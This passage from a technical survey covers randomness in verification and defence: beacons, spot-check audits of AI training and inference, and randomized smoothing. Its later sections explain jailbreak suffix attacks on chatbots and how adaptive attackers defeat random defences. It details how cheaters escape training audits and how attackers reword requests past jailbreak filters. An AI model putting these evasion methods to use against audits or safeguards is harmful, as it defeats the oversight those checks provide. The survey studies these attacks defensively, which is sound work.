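Several operators can run the beacon together. Each commits to a random number, they all reveal their numbers, and the beacon publishes the exclusive or of all of them. If even one operator draws honestly and keeps the number secret until the reveal, the others can't predict the result. But the operator who reveals last can compute the result first and withhold the number if the result is unwelcome. If the others then continue without that number, the operator has effectively had two draws, which can almost double a small chance of cheating successfully. A group of m operators who wait until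 the end can choose among up to 2^m results.

The threat of losing a deposit can discourage operators from withholding their numbers. A *verifiable delay function* makes withholding useless by putting the combined number through a computation that takes, say, an hour even on many machines but is quick to check. Nobody can yet know the result when the last operator has to decide whether to reveal its number.

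Companies, universities and other organizations jointly operate the drand beacon, which uses a shared signing key instead. Each operator holds one share of the key, and a fixed number of them must cooperate to sign the current round number. The random value is a hash of the signature. Only one valid signature exists for each round, so operators can't choose between results, and a few missing operators don't change the value. But if enough operators collude, they can compute every future value. The published values are public coins, but their unpredictability depends on keeping the key shares secret.

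Some systems use the hash of the next block in a blockchain to choose the challenge. A miner can discard a block with an unwelcome hash and try again, but loses the reward for that block. This method may be acceptable for checking a small computation, but it is a weak defence if a successful cheat is worth more than the reward.

### Spot checks of AI training and inference

Freivalds's check catches a single wrong entry among 100 million about half the time, because multiplying by the random vector r combines many entries into one number. A *spot check* recomputes only some randomly chosen pieces, so it can easily miss a small error.

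Suppose a developer commits to 1,000 segments of a training run, ten of which are false, and an auditor opens 100 at random. The cheat escapes only if all ten false segments are among the 900 unopened ones, which has probability

(900/1,000) × (899/999) × … × (891/991) ≈ 0.35.

The audit therefore catches at least one false segment about 65% of the time. If the auditor opens 300 segments, it catches one about 97% of the time. If only one segment is false, the chances are 10% and 30%. For large runs, the chance of detection depends much more on the share of false segments than on the total number of segments. Opening 300 segments catches a run with 1% false segments about 95% of the time, even if the run has a million segments.

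If the developer can retry in private, even the 97% audit gives almost no protection. Finding a sample that misses all ten segments takes about 36 tries on average, or less than half a second at 12.5 milliseconds a try.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) discussed spot checks as a way for regulators to verify how developers train large models. A developer would save snapshots of the model's weights during training, and the verifier would rerun training between a few pairs of neighboring snapshots. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added a way for developers to commit to the training seed in advance.

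*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher et al., 2026) tested spot checks on networks with up to about 500,000 parameters, tiny by current standards. The cheater stopped training early and made up the rest of the record. Statistical tests on the reported training data could hardly distinguish these records from honest ones. If a share s of the segments is false and the verifier reruns k of them, the cheater's chance of escaping detection should be at most (1 − s)^k. With 10% false segments and ten reruns, this limit is 35%. The measured escape rates were between 31% and 49%, depending on the type of network.

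The highest figure comes from 22 escapes in 45 runs. In 21 of those escapes, the verifier by chance drew no false segment. In the other, the verifier drew the segment in which training stopped, but enough of it was genuine to keep the error within the allowed tolerance. The verifier would need to rerun 29 segments to catch such cheats 95% of the time.

A trainer can also cheat if it can tell when the checks are over. To save storage, the trainer commits after each pass through the data, learns which segments the verifier wants and deletes the others. If the verifier always draws ten segments, a trainer who has seen all ten knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. Nguyen and colleagues suggest tossing a separate coin for each segment, so that the trainer can't predict later draws from earlier ones. They also note that the verifier should check that each segment starts where the previous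 one ended. Otherwise a trainer could submit segments from an honest run together with a different model. They didn't implement the commitments in their experiments, so this part of the design is untested.

In *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to the whole run before anyone draws the audit's random seed. The seed combines the commitments with a later beacon value or block hash. Different chips round numbers differently, so even an honest rerun doesn't match exactly. Su and colleagues measured these differences on honest runs and used them to limit how large a difference the audit accepts. None of the attacks they tried succeeded, including one that tried to change the model's behavior while staying within the limit. The audit wrongly rejected at most 1.1% of honest segments.

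The sampling formula doesn't cover cheating within the tolerance. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) makes this point about AI workflows whose steps give different results each time. Its auditor fixes a distance measure and a threshold when the parties commit, and accepts a rerun if the two results are close enough. Opening more segments can't expose a change that the threshold allows. The evidence for OVIG's limit is therefore a set of failed attacks, which is useful but doesn't bound every attack.

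Checks on *inference*, the use of a finished model, have similar gaps. Lim and Yong ran their system on Llama-2-70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and divided the computation into 163 pieces. They proved the first and last pieces, which tie the computation to the prompt and the answer, and three chosen at random from the other 161. Producing the proof took about 21 minutes, and checking it took 46 seconds. If one of the middle pieces is false, the chance of detecting it is 3 in 161, or 1.9%. If the same kind of cheating occurred in every audit, a 95% chance of detecting it at least once would require 160 independent audits.

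*TensorCommitments* (2026) combines both approaches. The prover commits to a record of the model's computation, and the verifier then picks a random point at which to compare polynomials that encode it. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so the verifier almost always detects a mismatch in the part it tests. But it tests only some layers, so a dishonest prover can commit consistently to the output of the wrong model and escape detection if the sample misses the difference.

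A method that needs less computation works for providers that serve publicly available models. In *DiFR* (2025), the customer and the provider share the seed used to sample the model's words, so the customer can rerun a few answers on a trusted copy and compare them. The provider can safely know the seed in advance, because its purpose is to make the answers repeatable, but the provider must not know which answers the customer will check.

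### When the attacker sees the randomness first

Some programs must draw their random values before the attacker has finished. An internet router may receive far more traffic than it can store, so it keeps a small running summary, or *sketch*. Suppose it needs to square each address's packet count and sum the results, which gives a large total when a few addresses dominate. Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, describe a classic method that needs only one counter. The router randomly assigns each address a plus or minus sign, adds or subtracts that address's packets accordingly, and squares the final count.

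If two addresses send 3 and 4 packets, the squared counter is 49 when their signs match and 1 when they don't. The average is 25, the correct sum of squares (9 + 16). But an attacker who knows the signs can send 1,000 packets from a plus address and 1,000 from a minus address, leaving the counter at zero when the true sum of squares is two million. Drawing new signs at the end would stop the attack, but the router would have to reprocess all the traffic, which it hasn't stored.

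*The White-Box Adversarial Data Stream Model* (Ajtai, Braverman and colleagues, 2022) studies what is still possible against an attacker who can see an algorithm's internal state. In each round, the attacker sends an item, the algorithm draws fresh random bits and updates its answer, and the attacker then sees the algorithm's entire memory and all the random bits before choosing the next item. A noise-adding image classifier would face a similar attacker if it published its noise before receiving the image.

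For many problems this rules out small sketches. Against an attacker with unlimited computing power, estimating the sum of squares to within a certain constant factor takes memory proportional to n, the number of possible addresses. Woodruff and Zhou also show that if the algorithm can keep k random bits hidden, the required memory is at least proportional to n/2^k. Each secret bit halves this lower bound, so for a million addresses, about 20 secret bits make it trivial.

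Randomness can help even when nothing is secret. Ajtai and colleagues found an algorithm that identifies the most frequent items in a long stream with less memory than the best deterministic one. It samples the stream using fresh random bits, so an attacker can't know in advance which items it will keep.

They also used cryptography to estimate how many different addresses appear in a stream. Their algorithm divides the addresses into blocks, multiplies each block's packet counts by a public random matrix modulo a fixed number, and counts the blocks with a nonzero result. With a million addresses in blocks of 1,000, the estimate can be too low by a factor of up to 1,000, but the method also works when items can be removed from the stream. To hide a block, the attacker has to find packet counts that aren't all zero but give a result of zero. Such counts exist, and the attacker knows the matrix,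 so the algorithm is safe only if finding them is infeasible. Its security, like ML-KEM's, depends on an assumption about lattices.

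## Randomized smoothing of classifiers

*Randomized smoothing* protects an image classifier by adding random noise to each image after the attacker has chosen it. It has to withstand white-box attackers, who know everything except the noise that will be added.

The threat comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a classifier give a wrong answer, often too slightly for people to see. Random changes of the same size rarely fool a network. The attacker uses the network's weights to work out whether brightening or darkening each pixel makes a wrong answer more likely, adjusts all the pixels slightly to match, and repeats. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that most defences that seemed to stop such attacks later failed against stronger attacks.

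A certificate guarantees that no change to the input within a stated limit will alter the classifier's prediction, whatever method the attacker uses. The limit is usually a distance. If images are lists of numbers between 0 and 1, the distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Within a distance of 1, an attacker can change one value from black to white, or 1,000 values by 8/255 each.

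Smoothing starts with an ordinary classifier f, the *base classifier*. The defender adds independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the image x. The *smoothed classifier* g returns the class that f is most likely to return for the noisy image:

g(x) = the class c that maximizes P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε is the noise.

### The certified radius

Suppose that f returns class A with probability at least pA under this noise, and every other class with probability at most pB. Cohen and colleagues proved that g then returns A for every image closer to x than

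R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For instance, 99% of values fall below 2.326, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326 and, by symmetry, Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.326. If σ = 0.5, pA is at least 0.99, and pB is at most 0.01, the radius is (0.5/2) × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16.

The proof is based on the worst base classifier that fits the known probabilities. The noisy copies of the image x form a round cloud. If the attacker moves the image to x + δ, its noisy copies form an identical cloud shifted by δ. The defender knows that f returns A on at least 99% of the first cloud. The worst f that meets this condition returns A on the smallest possible share of the second cloud.

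To make it as small as possible, f should return A only at points that are much likelier in the first cloud than in the second. This is the idea of the *Neyman–Pearson lemma* from statistics. To cover a required share of one distribution while covering as little as possible of another, take the points with the highest likelihood ratio first. For the two clouds, the ratio at a point z is

exp((|δ|² − 2δ·(z − x)) / 2σ²),

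which depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The worst f therefore divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and returns A on the side where x lies.

To contain 99% of the first cloud, this boundary must be 2.326 standard deviations from x, a distance of 1.163. If the attacker moves the image by 1, the center of the second cloud is still 0.163 short of the boundary, and A's share of that cloud is Φ(0.326), or 63%. If the attacker moves the image by 1.2, A's share falls to 47% and the answer can change. In general, A's share is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − |δ|/σ), and by the same argument any other class's share is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + |δ|/σ). A's share remains the largest as long as |δ| is less than R.

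Cohen and colleagues also showed that R is the largest radius that can be certified from these probabilities alone, because the worst-case classifier with these probabilities changes its answer just beyond R.

The proof assumes nothing about f, which can be a network of any size, so knowing the weights and σ doesn't help an attacker inside the radius. The ideal classifier g averages over all possible noise, so it is a fixed function with no sampled value to learn. An attacker who studies g may find adversarial examples outside the radius, but none exist inside it.

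### The classifier that actually runs

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large neural network, so the defender estimates it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues ran f on 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the leading class, then on 100,000 fresh copies to count how often that class came up. They used a standard statistical formula to convert the count into a lower bound on pA with 99.9% confidence. They used one minus this bound for pB, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(pA).

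The sample size limits the certified radius. Even if all the copies agree, the radius is at most 1.5σ with 100 copies, 3.2σ with 10,000, and 3.8σ with 100,000.

A prediction without a certificate needs fewer copies. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, a standard collection of photos in 1,000 classes. If the vote is too close, the program abstains. An attacker can exploit this by moving the image until A has only slightly more than half of the votes. The ideal classifier g still returns A, but the program will often abstain. The certificate rules out a change in g's answer, but it doesn't prevent these abstentions.

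The 99.9% confidence is a probability over noise that is independent of the image. The threat model in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) lets the attacker know the weights and the original image, but the defender draws new noise for each query after the attacker has chosen the change. The defender needs no permanent secret and can publish the noise afterward so that others can check the vote.

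If the defender instead always used one known noise vector, the classifier would be f with a constant added to its input, and an attacker could fool it in the same way as any unprotected network. With 100 known vectors, the attacker would look for an image that f misclassifies under most of them.

Repeated queries also raise the chance of a statistical error. If each query has a 0.1% chance of an error, a thousand queries have up to a 63% chance of at least one. A stricter error limit has little downside, as the following calculation shows.

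### Publishing the noise first

Hoeffding's inequality says that an average of n independent yes-or-no samples differs from the true probability by t or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nt²). To estimate one probability to within 0.05, with a failure chance of 0.001, the defender therefore needs

n = ln(2/0.001) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 1,520 samples.

A failure chance of one in a billion needs only about 4,280.

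Now suppose the defender publishes a fixed list of noise vectors before the attacker chooses an image. The estimate must then be accurate for every possible image at once. CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, uses 32 × 32 pixels with three colors of 8 bits each. That makes 24,576 bits, or 2^24,576 possible images. The chance that at least one estimate fails is at most the sum of the individual chances, a rule known as the *union bound*. Keeping the total at 0.001 takes

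n = (ln(2/0.001) + 24,576 × ln 2) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 3.4 million samples.

This is about 2,240 times as many as for a single image, but the noise no longer has to be fresh or hidden. Unless the list is among the 0.1% for which the guarantee fails, even an attacker with unlimited time can't find an image for which the estimate is off by 0.05 or more. The same image always gets the same answer, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a query, and anyone can reproduce the vote. Naor's commitment scheme similarly makes its random string long enough to cover every pair of seeds, so the string can be published early.

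The developer must fix the network before drawing the list, because someone who chose the weights afterward could fit them to the noise. The computation is also slow. At the speed of the 2019 experiments, 3.4 million runs take about eight and a half minutes per CIFAR-10 image. For an ImageNet photo of 224 × 224 pixels, the same calculation requires about 167 million samples, which would take two days.

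These numbers are sufficient but have not been shown to be necessary. The union bound counts every image as a separate chance of failure, although similar images will often fail together, and most of the 2^24,576 images are nowhere near a real photo. A much shorter list may therefore be safe. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which smoothing with a fixed seed was about as robust as smoothing with fresh noise, though failed attacks don't prove a bound.

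### Certified accuracy since 2019

*Certified accuracy* at radius r is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least r. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. No other type of certificate had come close to that accuracy on images of that size. Certifying each image took 110 seconds. With the same number of noise samples per image, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet test images takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, according to *RRISE* (2026).

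A larger σ adds more noise, which allows larger radii but hides more of the picture. In 2019, ordinary accuracy on ImageNet was 67% with σ = 0.25 and 44% with σ = 1.

The base classifier also has to classify noisy images correctly. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on such images, while many later systems first remove the noise with a diffusion model, the type of network used in many image generators. The proof still applies because the denoiser and the classifier together form another base classifier f. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) noticed that the denoiser sometimes estimates the noise incorrectly and returns a distorted picture. They searched for noise that caused severe distortions and trained the classifier on the resulting images.

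*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) lets the noise level depend on the image. Without a safeguard, an attacker could alter the image to change the noise level, which would break the proof. The method therefore also smooths the network that chooses the level, which certifies that the choice stays the same within some radius. The final certificate uses the smaller of this radius and the classifier's, and the two failure probabilities add up. The proof checker Lean has verified the theory. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 for standard smoothing.

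Other certificates use no noise. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build a network whose output can't change by more than its input does. They guarantee this by using operations that preserve distances, such as rotations. In the two-class case, if the score is 0.3 above the decision threshold, an attacker must change the image by at least 0.3 to alter the answer. One run of the network gives a certificate with no statistical error.

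Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the computation differently, by using one noisy run to decide whether to trust an answer. They first set the threshold for trust by running the full method on a few hundred images. On average, at most 5% of future inputs should be approved with a label the attacker has changed. This guarantee is much weaker than a certificate for each image. The errors could be concentrated in one class, and the proof assumes that the attacker doesn't control which original images arrive. An attacker who can pick vulnerable images could succeed far more than 5% of the time.

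The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at several radii:

| Work | Network runs per image | 0.14 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 100,000 | – | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 10,000 | – | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | 10,000, plus choosing the noise level | – | 61% | 48% | 17% | – |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | 1, no noise | 41% | – | 22% | – | – |
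| Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026 (average guarantee) | 51 | 49% | 28% | – | – | – |

Results have improved since 2019, but the highest figures come from only 100 test images, so the 74% is uncertain by about nine percentage points. The first two rows also use the best noise level for each radius, whereas a deployed system must use one level chosen in advance. Sun and colleagues' row describes a single system, but in their own tests an ordinary smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5 did better at radii of 0.5 and 1.0, with 64% and 52%. That classifier can't certify a radius of 2.0, because 10,000 samples allow at most 3.2σ, or 1.6.

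*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. The method approximates the network by a linear function near the image and samples from the resulting distribution. Its statistical confidence covers the sampling but not the approximation, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those for standard smoothing. The approximation is meant for small noise, but noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves a 224 × 224 photo by a distance of about 194. Lin and colleagues offer a theoretical argument that their certificates remain valid, but it has to justify much more than the proof for standard smoothing does.

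If the noise has only a few possible values, the defender can try them all and compute the average exactly, which leaves no random sample for an attacker to predict and no chance that the guarantee fails. In 2020 Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi used this method, called *deterministic smoothing*, against stickers and other small patches. Suppose an image is 32 pixels wide and the classifier votes 32 times, each time seeing only a different band four pixels wide. A patch five pixels wide can touch at most eight bands, so it can move at most eight votes from the leading class to the runner-up. A lead of more than 16 votes is therefore safe.

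### Rounding, size and real attacks

The proof of the radius assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. When a program adds noise to a pixel value, rounding leaves a pattern in the last digits that can reveal the original value. A classifier built to read this pattern can tell two clouds of noisy inputs apart where the theory says they overlap. In 2023 Václav Voráček and Matthias Hein showed a case in which smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 although an adversarial example existed at a distance of 0.8. They also described a method that avoids the problem with almost no extra computation. An ordinary network is unlikely to read such patterns by accident, but a dishonest supplier could build one that does. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) demonstrated a further risk, that tampering with the noise source can produce false certificates.

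A given radius also covers a smaller change per value in larger images. A 224 × 224 color photo has 150,528 values, and changing each by one brightness level out of 255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.52. A certificate of radius 1 therefore doesn't cover a one-level change to every value in the photo, but it does cover a four-level change to every value in a CIFAR-10 image.

Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images also tolerate more noise. Averaging each block of 16 pixels turns a 224 × 224 image into a 56 × 56 one and cuts the noise to a quarter. The larger image can therefore take four times the σ for the same visible detail, which makes the radius four times as large. The total size of a uniform change to all pixels also grows fourfold, so the radius keeps pace with it. However, the smoothing results in the table use a σ of 1 or less. Avrim Blum and colleagues proved in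 2020 that any distribution that protects every base classifier against a fixed change to all pixels needs noise that grows with the square root of the number of pixels. If the extra pixels carry new detail, that much noise eventually hides it.

Many real attacks don't stay within a small distance. A sticker that turns 20 × 20 black pixels white moves the image by about 35. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that rotating or shifting a picture usually falls outside the certified limit as well. They also stress that a certificate doesn't show an answer is correct. An adversarial example can also have a certificate, and a classifier that ignores its input could certify every image.

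A certificate is still useful if the defender has good reason to assume that the attacker can change an image by a distance of at most r. If the image that arrives has a certified radius larger than r, the smoothed classifier would have given the original image the same answer.

Cullen and colleagues warn that attackers can use certificates to see where searching is pointless, and recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. Hiding them can slow down an attacker who has no access to the weights, but a white-box attacker can compute them. The proof inside the radius holds whether or not the certificates are secret.

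### Certificates for language models

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) notes that Gaussian noise can't be applied directly to text, because text consists of separate tokens (words or pieces of words). For example, there is no word 0.3 of the way from "cat" to "dog". A defender can instead delete or replace tokens at random.

Randomly deleting tokens gives a provable robustness guarantee for text classifiers. Suppose the defender deletes each token independently with probability 0.9, and the classifier returns class A for 99% of the shortened copies. If an attacker inserts three tokens, all three are deleted in 0.9³, or 73%, of the copies, and the rest of the text has the same distribution as before. The classifier therefore still returns A for at least 0.73 × 0.99, or 72%, of all copies. The same calculation guarantees A a majority for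 up to six insertions. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the classifier works or how the attacker chose the words, but the classifier must judge each copy from about a tenth of the text.

Zargarbashi and colleagues tested a certificate of this family on a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. Certified accuracy was 85% when the attacker was limited to one edit (inserting, deleting or replacing a token), 60% for three edits and 15% for five.

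Chatbots are harder to protect than classifiers. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to give harmful answers it would normally refuse to give, and one common type adds a string of odd characters to the end of a request. SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, makes several copies of the prompt and changes random characters in each. It runs the model on every copy, takes a majority vote on whether the jailbreak worked, and returns one of the answers that match the majority result.

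*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the formal certificate. It assumes that the added string is *k-unstable*, which means that the attack always fails once at least k of the string's characters have changed. If this happens in a single copy with probability a, the defence succeeds with the probability that at least half of N copies resist:

the sum of C(N, t) aᵗ (1 − a)^(N−t) over all t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

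Suppose an attacker writes the last 20 characters of a 100-character prompt. The defender makes copies of the prompt and changes ten random characters in each. If changing at least two of the attacker's characters makes the attack fail, it fails on a single copy about 64% of the time and against a vote among ten copies about 89% of the time.

The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the attack string always fails after k changes. The attacker chooses the string, and an adaptive attacker can search for one that survives more changes. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that the assumption rarely holds even for existing attacks, whose success rates fall gradually as more characters change. The paper therefore assumes only that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes. If ε is 0.2 in the example, the guarantee falls from 89% to about 65%. This weaker assumption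 is more realistic, but ε is measured on known attacks, so it gives no bound on a new attack designed to survive more changes. In contrast, the image certificate covers every change of a given size.

A newer defence disrupts the prompt and then repairs it before the model answers. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyzes this type of smoothing defence in general and reports that its own version withstood both established and adaptive attacks.

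*Erase-and-check*, which Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, makes no assumption about how fragile the attack is, and its basic form uses no randomness. It uses a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. To protect against attacks that append up to 20 tokens, the defender runs the filter on the full prompt and on the versions with the last one, two, and so on up to 20 tokens removed. The defender rejects the prompt if the filter labels any version harmful. One of these 21 versions is the original request without the attacker's addition, so if the filter labels that request harmful, the defender will reject it with any addition of up to 20 tokens. This holds even if the attacker knows the filter's weights.

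The guarantee requires more computation and causes more false alarms. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of the texts it checks could reject up to 21% of harmless prompts. If the attacker may insert tokens anywhere, the number of versions to check grows quickly, reaching 166,751 for a prompt of 100 tokens with up to three insertions. The guarantee also depends on the filter detecting the plain request, so an attacker who rewords the request until the filter accepts it doesn't need to add any tokens.

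## Random defences that come without a proof

Randomized smoothing comes with a proof that limits what any attacker can do within a certain distance. Many other defences also use randomness, but the only evidence that they work is that certain attacks failed.

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) proposed a typical random defence for image classifiers. It enlarges a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then puts it at a random position on a black background of 331 × 331 pixels. This gives 12,528 possible patterns, or just under 14 bits of entropy. The network needed no retraining and still recognized at least 97% of the images it had recognized without the defence.

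The idea is that an adversarial example depends on thousands of tiny changes lining up, and resizing disturbs that alignment. The defence worked very well against attackers who didn't know about the resizing. One strong attack reduced an unprotected network's accuracy to 0%, while the protected network's accuracy was 96.9%. Combined with adversarial training, the method came second in a 2017 competition with 107 teams.

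Xie and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the method and prepared their images against a small set of patterns. The strongest of these attacks cut accuracy to 32.8%. They called an attack on all 12,528 patterns "computationally impossible" and didn't test one.

### Attacking the average

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, carried out such an attack within a few months, using a method called *expectation over transformation* (EOT). The attacker looks for a single image that fools the classifier on average over all the random patterns. If t is a random transformation, f the classifier and L a measure of how wrong its answer is, the attacker changes the image x a little at a time to increase

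E[L(f(t(x)))],

where E is the average over t. To do this, the attacker needs the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can draw, say, 30 transformations, compute a gradient for each and take the mean. Suppose brightening one pixel raises the error by 3 under half of the transformations and lowers it by 1 under the other half. The average effect is +1, so the attacker brightens the pixel, then draws new transformations for the next step.

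An attack by Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the resizing defence from 32.8% to 0% without changing any pixel value by more than about 8 levels out of 255. They counted an image as a success only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

The attacker in this test knew the weights and the distribution, and succeeded without knowing the sampled values. Entropy helps only if different sampled values require different attacks. An attack aimed at one memory address works for only one offset, but one altered image can work for practically all 12,528 patterns.

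Other designers had also relied on the attacker not knowing the random draw. In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2018) randomly removed pixels and filled them in again, or rebuilt the picture from patches of clean images. They credited part of the defence's strength to its "inherent randomness". Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 0% too. Of nine defences at a leading 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a certificate, seven relied mainly on making gradients hard to use, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partially.

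### A barrage of transformations

One response was to add far more randomness. Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, combined many weak defences, such as noise, blurring, color changes and compression, in random order and with random strengths. Choosing five of 25 transformations in random order gives about 6.4 million sequences, before counting the strengths. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the hope is that an attacker would need too many samples to estimate the average. Raff and colleagues reported accuracy under attack up to 24 times that of earlier work.

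The defence, BaRT, went unbroken for about three years. Some of its transformations have no usable gradient, so Raff and colleagues had trained small neural networks to imitate them and used those networks' gradients in their attack. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) found that the imitations were poor. Cropping can move a pixel a long way across a 224-pixel-wide image, but each output pixel of an imitating network could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away.

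A rebuilt version of BaRT, tested on photos in ten classes, had 88% accuracy without an attack and 52% under an attack that used imitations of the transformations. A simpler attack, which treated the transformations as if they did nothing, reduced accuracy to 36%. Using exact gradients wherever they existed reduced it to 25%.

Sitawarin and colleagues then built the best defence of this type they could, using 33 transformations with usable gradients and tuning their strengths automatically. The results depended heavily on the attack:

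| Attack on the tuned defence | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 89% |
| AutoAttack, a standard test suite, with EOT | 85% |
| Ordinary EOT | 71% |
| The researchers' improved attack | 6% |

The improved attack used a different measure of error and a better way of combining noisy gradients from successive steps. A designer who had stopped testing at AutoAttack would have reported that the defence lost only about four percentage points of accuracy under attack. On smaller images, accuracy was 34% under ordinary EOT and 30% under the improved attack, a much narrower gap, so testing with ordinary EOT doesn't always overstate robustness this badly.

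### Why small random changes protect so little

Attackers often don't need to average several gradients at each step, because each step uses a new random draw and a long series of small steps averages over the randomness. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, repeated attacks on five defences that earlier researchers had broken by averaging, but used only one gradient per step. With smaller steps or more of them where needed, between 96% and 100% of the attacks still succeeded. Against random resizing, 200 gradient computations were enough, compared with 30,000 in the earlier attack. Explicit averaging helped only when the noise was large.

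Larger random changes also make ordinary images harder for the classifier to recognize, so developers train it on transformed images until its answers hardly depend on the transformation. But then the transformation does little to disrupt an attack either.

Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that sorts numbers into two classes. The numbers in each class follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on −1 for one class and +1 for the other. The classifier goes by the number's sign, and the attacker may shift a number by up to 1. The defender adds random noise with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The third column below is the product of the first two.

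| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Correct answers that survive the attack | All answers that are correct and survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Noise added, threshold moved to match | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| The same, with a majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

With the noise, the share of all numbers that the classifier gets right under attack stays at 50%. The apparent rise in robustness from 59.4% to 70.4% occurs only because the classifier gets fewer easy cases right to begin with. Moving the threshold and taking a vote restore the original accuracy and remove the apparent gain.

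The values in the last column of this toy example are exactly equal only for these settings, but Gao and colleagues saw the same trade-off in real networks. When they trained a classifier to handle up to six BaRT transformations, its ordinary accuracy rose above 90%, and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%.

### Freezing the noise

Fresh randomness can also make a defence worse, because an attacker who fails can try the same input again and may get a different result. Suppose a classifier labels an altered image correctly with probability p on each independent try. It labels the image correctly on all N tries with probability p^N. With p = 0.99, that probability falls to 37% after 100 tries.

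Lucas and colleagues call this the *nag factor*, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. The attacker resubmits the same image and needs to see only the label. Fixed noise prevents this because the same image always gets the same label.

Suppose an attacker has 1,000 altered images, each of which the classifier labels correctly 90% of the time. On a single try, about 900 get the right label whether the noise is fresh or fixed. With fixed noise, those 900 stay correct on every later try. With fresh noise, only about 349 are labelled correctly on all of ten tries, and about five on all of fifty. Lucas and colleagues confirmed the effect on randomized smoothing, which was less accurate under repeated tries than a fixed-noise version, even with a vote over 100 noisy copies.

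Fixed noise might seem to give a white-box attacker an easier target. To test this, Lucas and colleagues ran gradient attacks on three defences with fresh and with fixed noise:

- For smoothing, the two versions were about equally robust once the vote included five or more copies.
- For a defence that adds noise and then moves the image toward what a second function of the network considers likely, the results were nearly identical.
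- DiffPure, which adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model, kept 88% accuracy with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed seed and 83% when it alternated between two. With three seeds it was as robust as with fresh noise.

The researchers conclude that most of the robustness comes from voting or denoising, which don't need fresh randomness. That fits the first two cases well, but DiffPure lost 21 percentage points with a single seed, although two known seeds recovered most of them. DiffPure's figures date from early 2023 and come from an attack in AutoAttack. The same suite left Sitawarin and colleagues' defence at 85%, whereas a better attack left it at 6%. The 88% may therefore reflect a weak attack more than a strong defence, and the weak attack could also explain part of the gap between fresh and fixed noise.

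A fixed defence is also easier to test. Lucas and colleagues check a grid of points on a slice, with one to six dimensions, through the space of possible images. If the grid finds adversarial examples that a gradient search misses, the defence has made them harder to find but has not removed them. On one network whose design had already proved misleading, a single gradient search found 63% of the images known to be vulnerable, while the grid found 95%.

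They recommend avoiding randomness where possible and publishing a fixed version of any defence that uses it. Fixed noise doesn't stop an attacker who changes the image slightly between tries, so a service still has to limit or monitor queries.

### Attackers who only see answers

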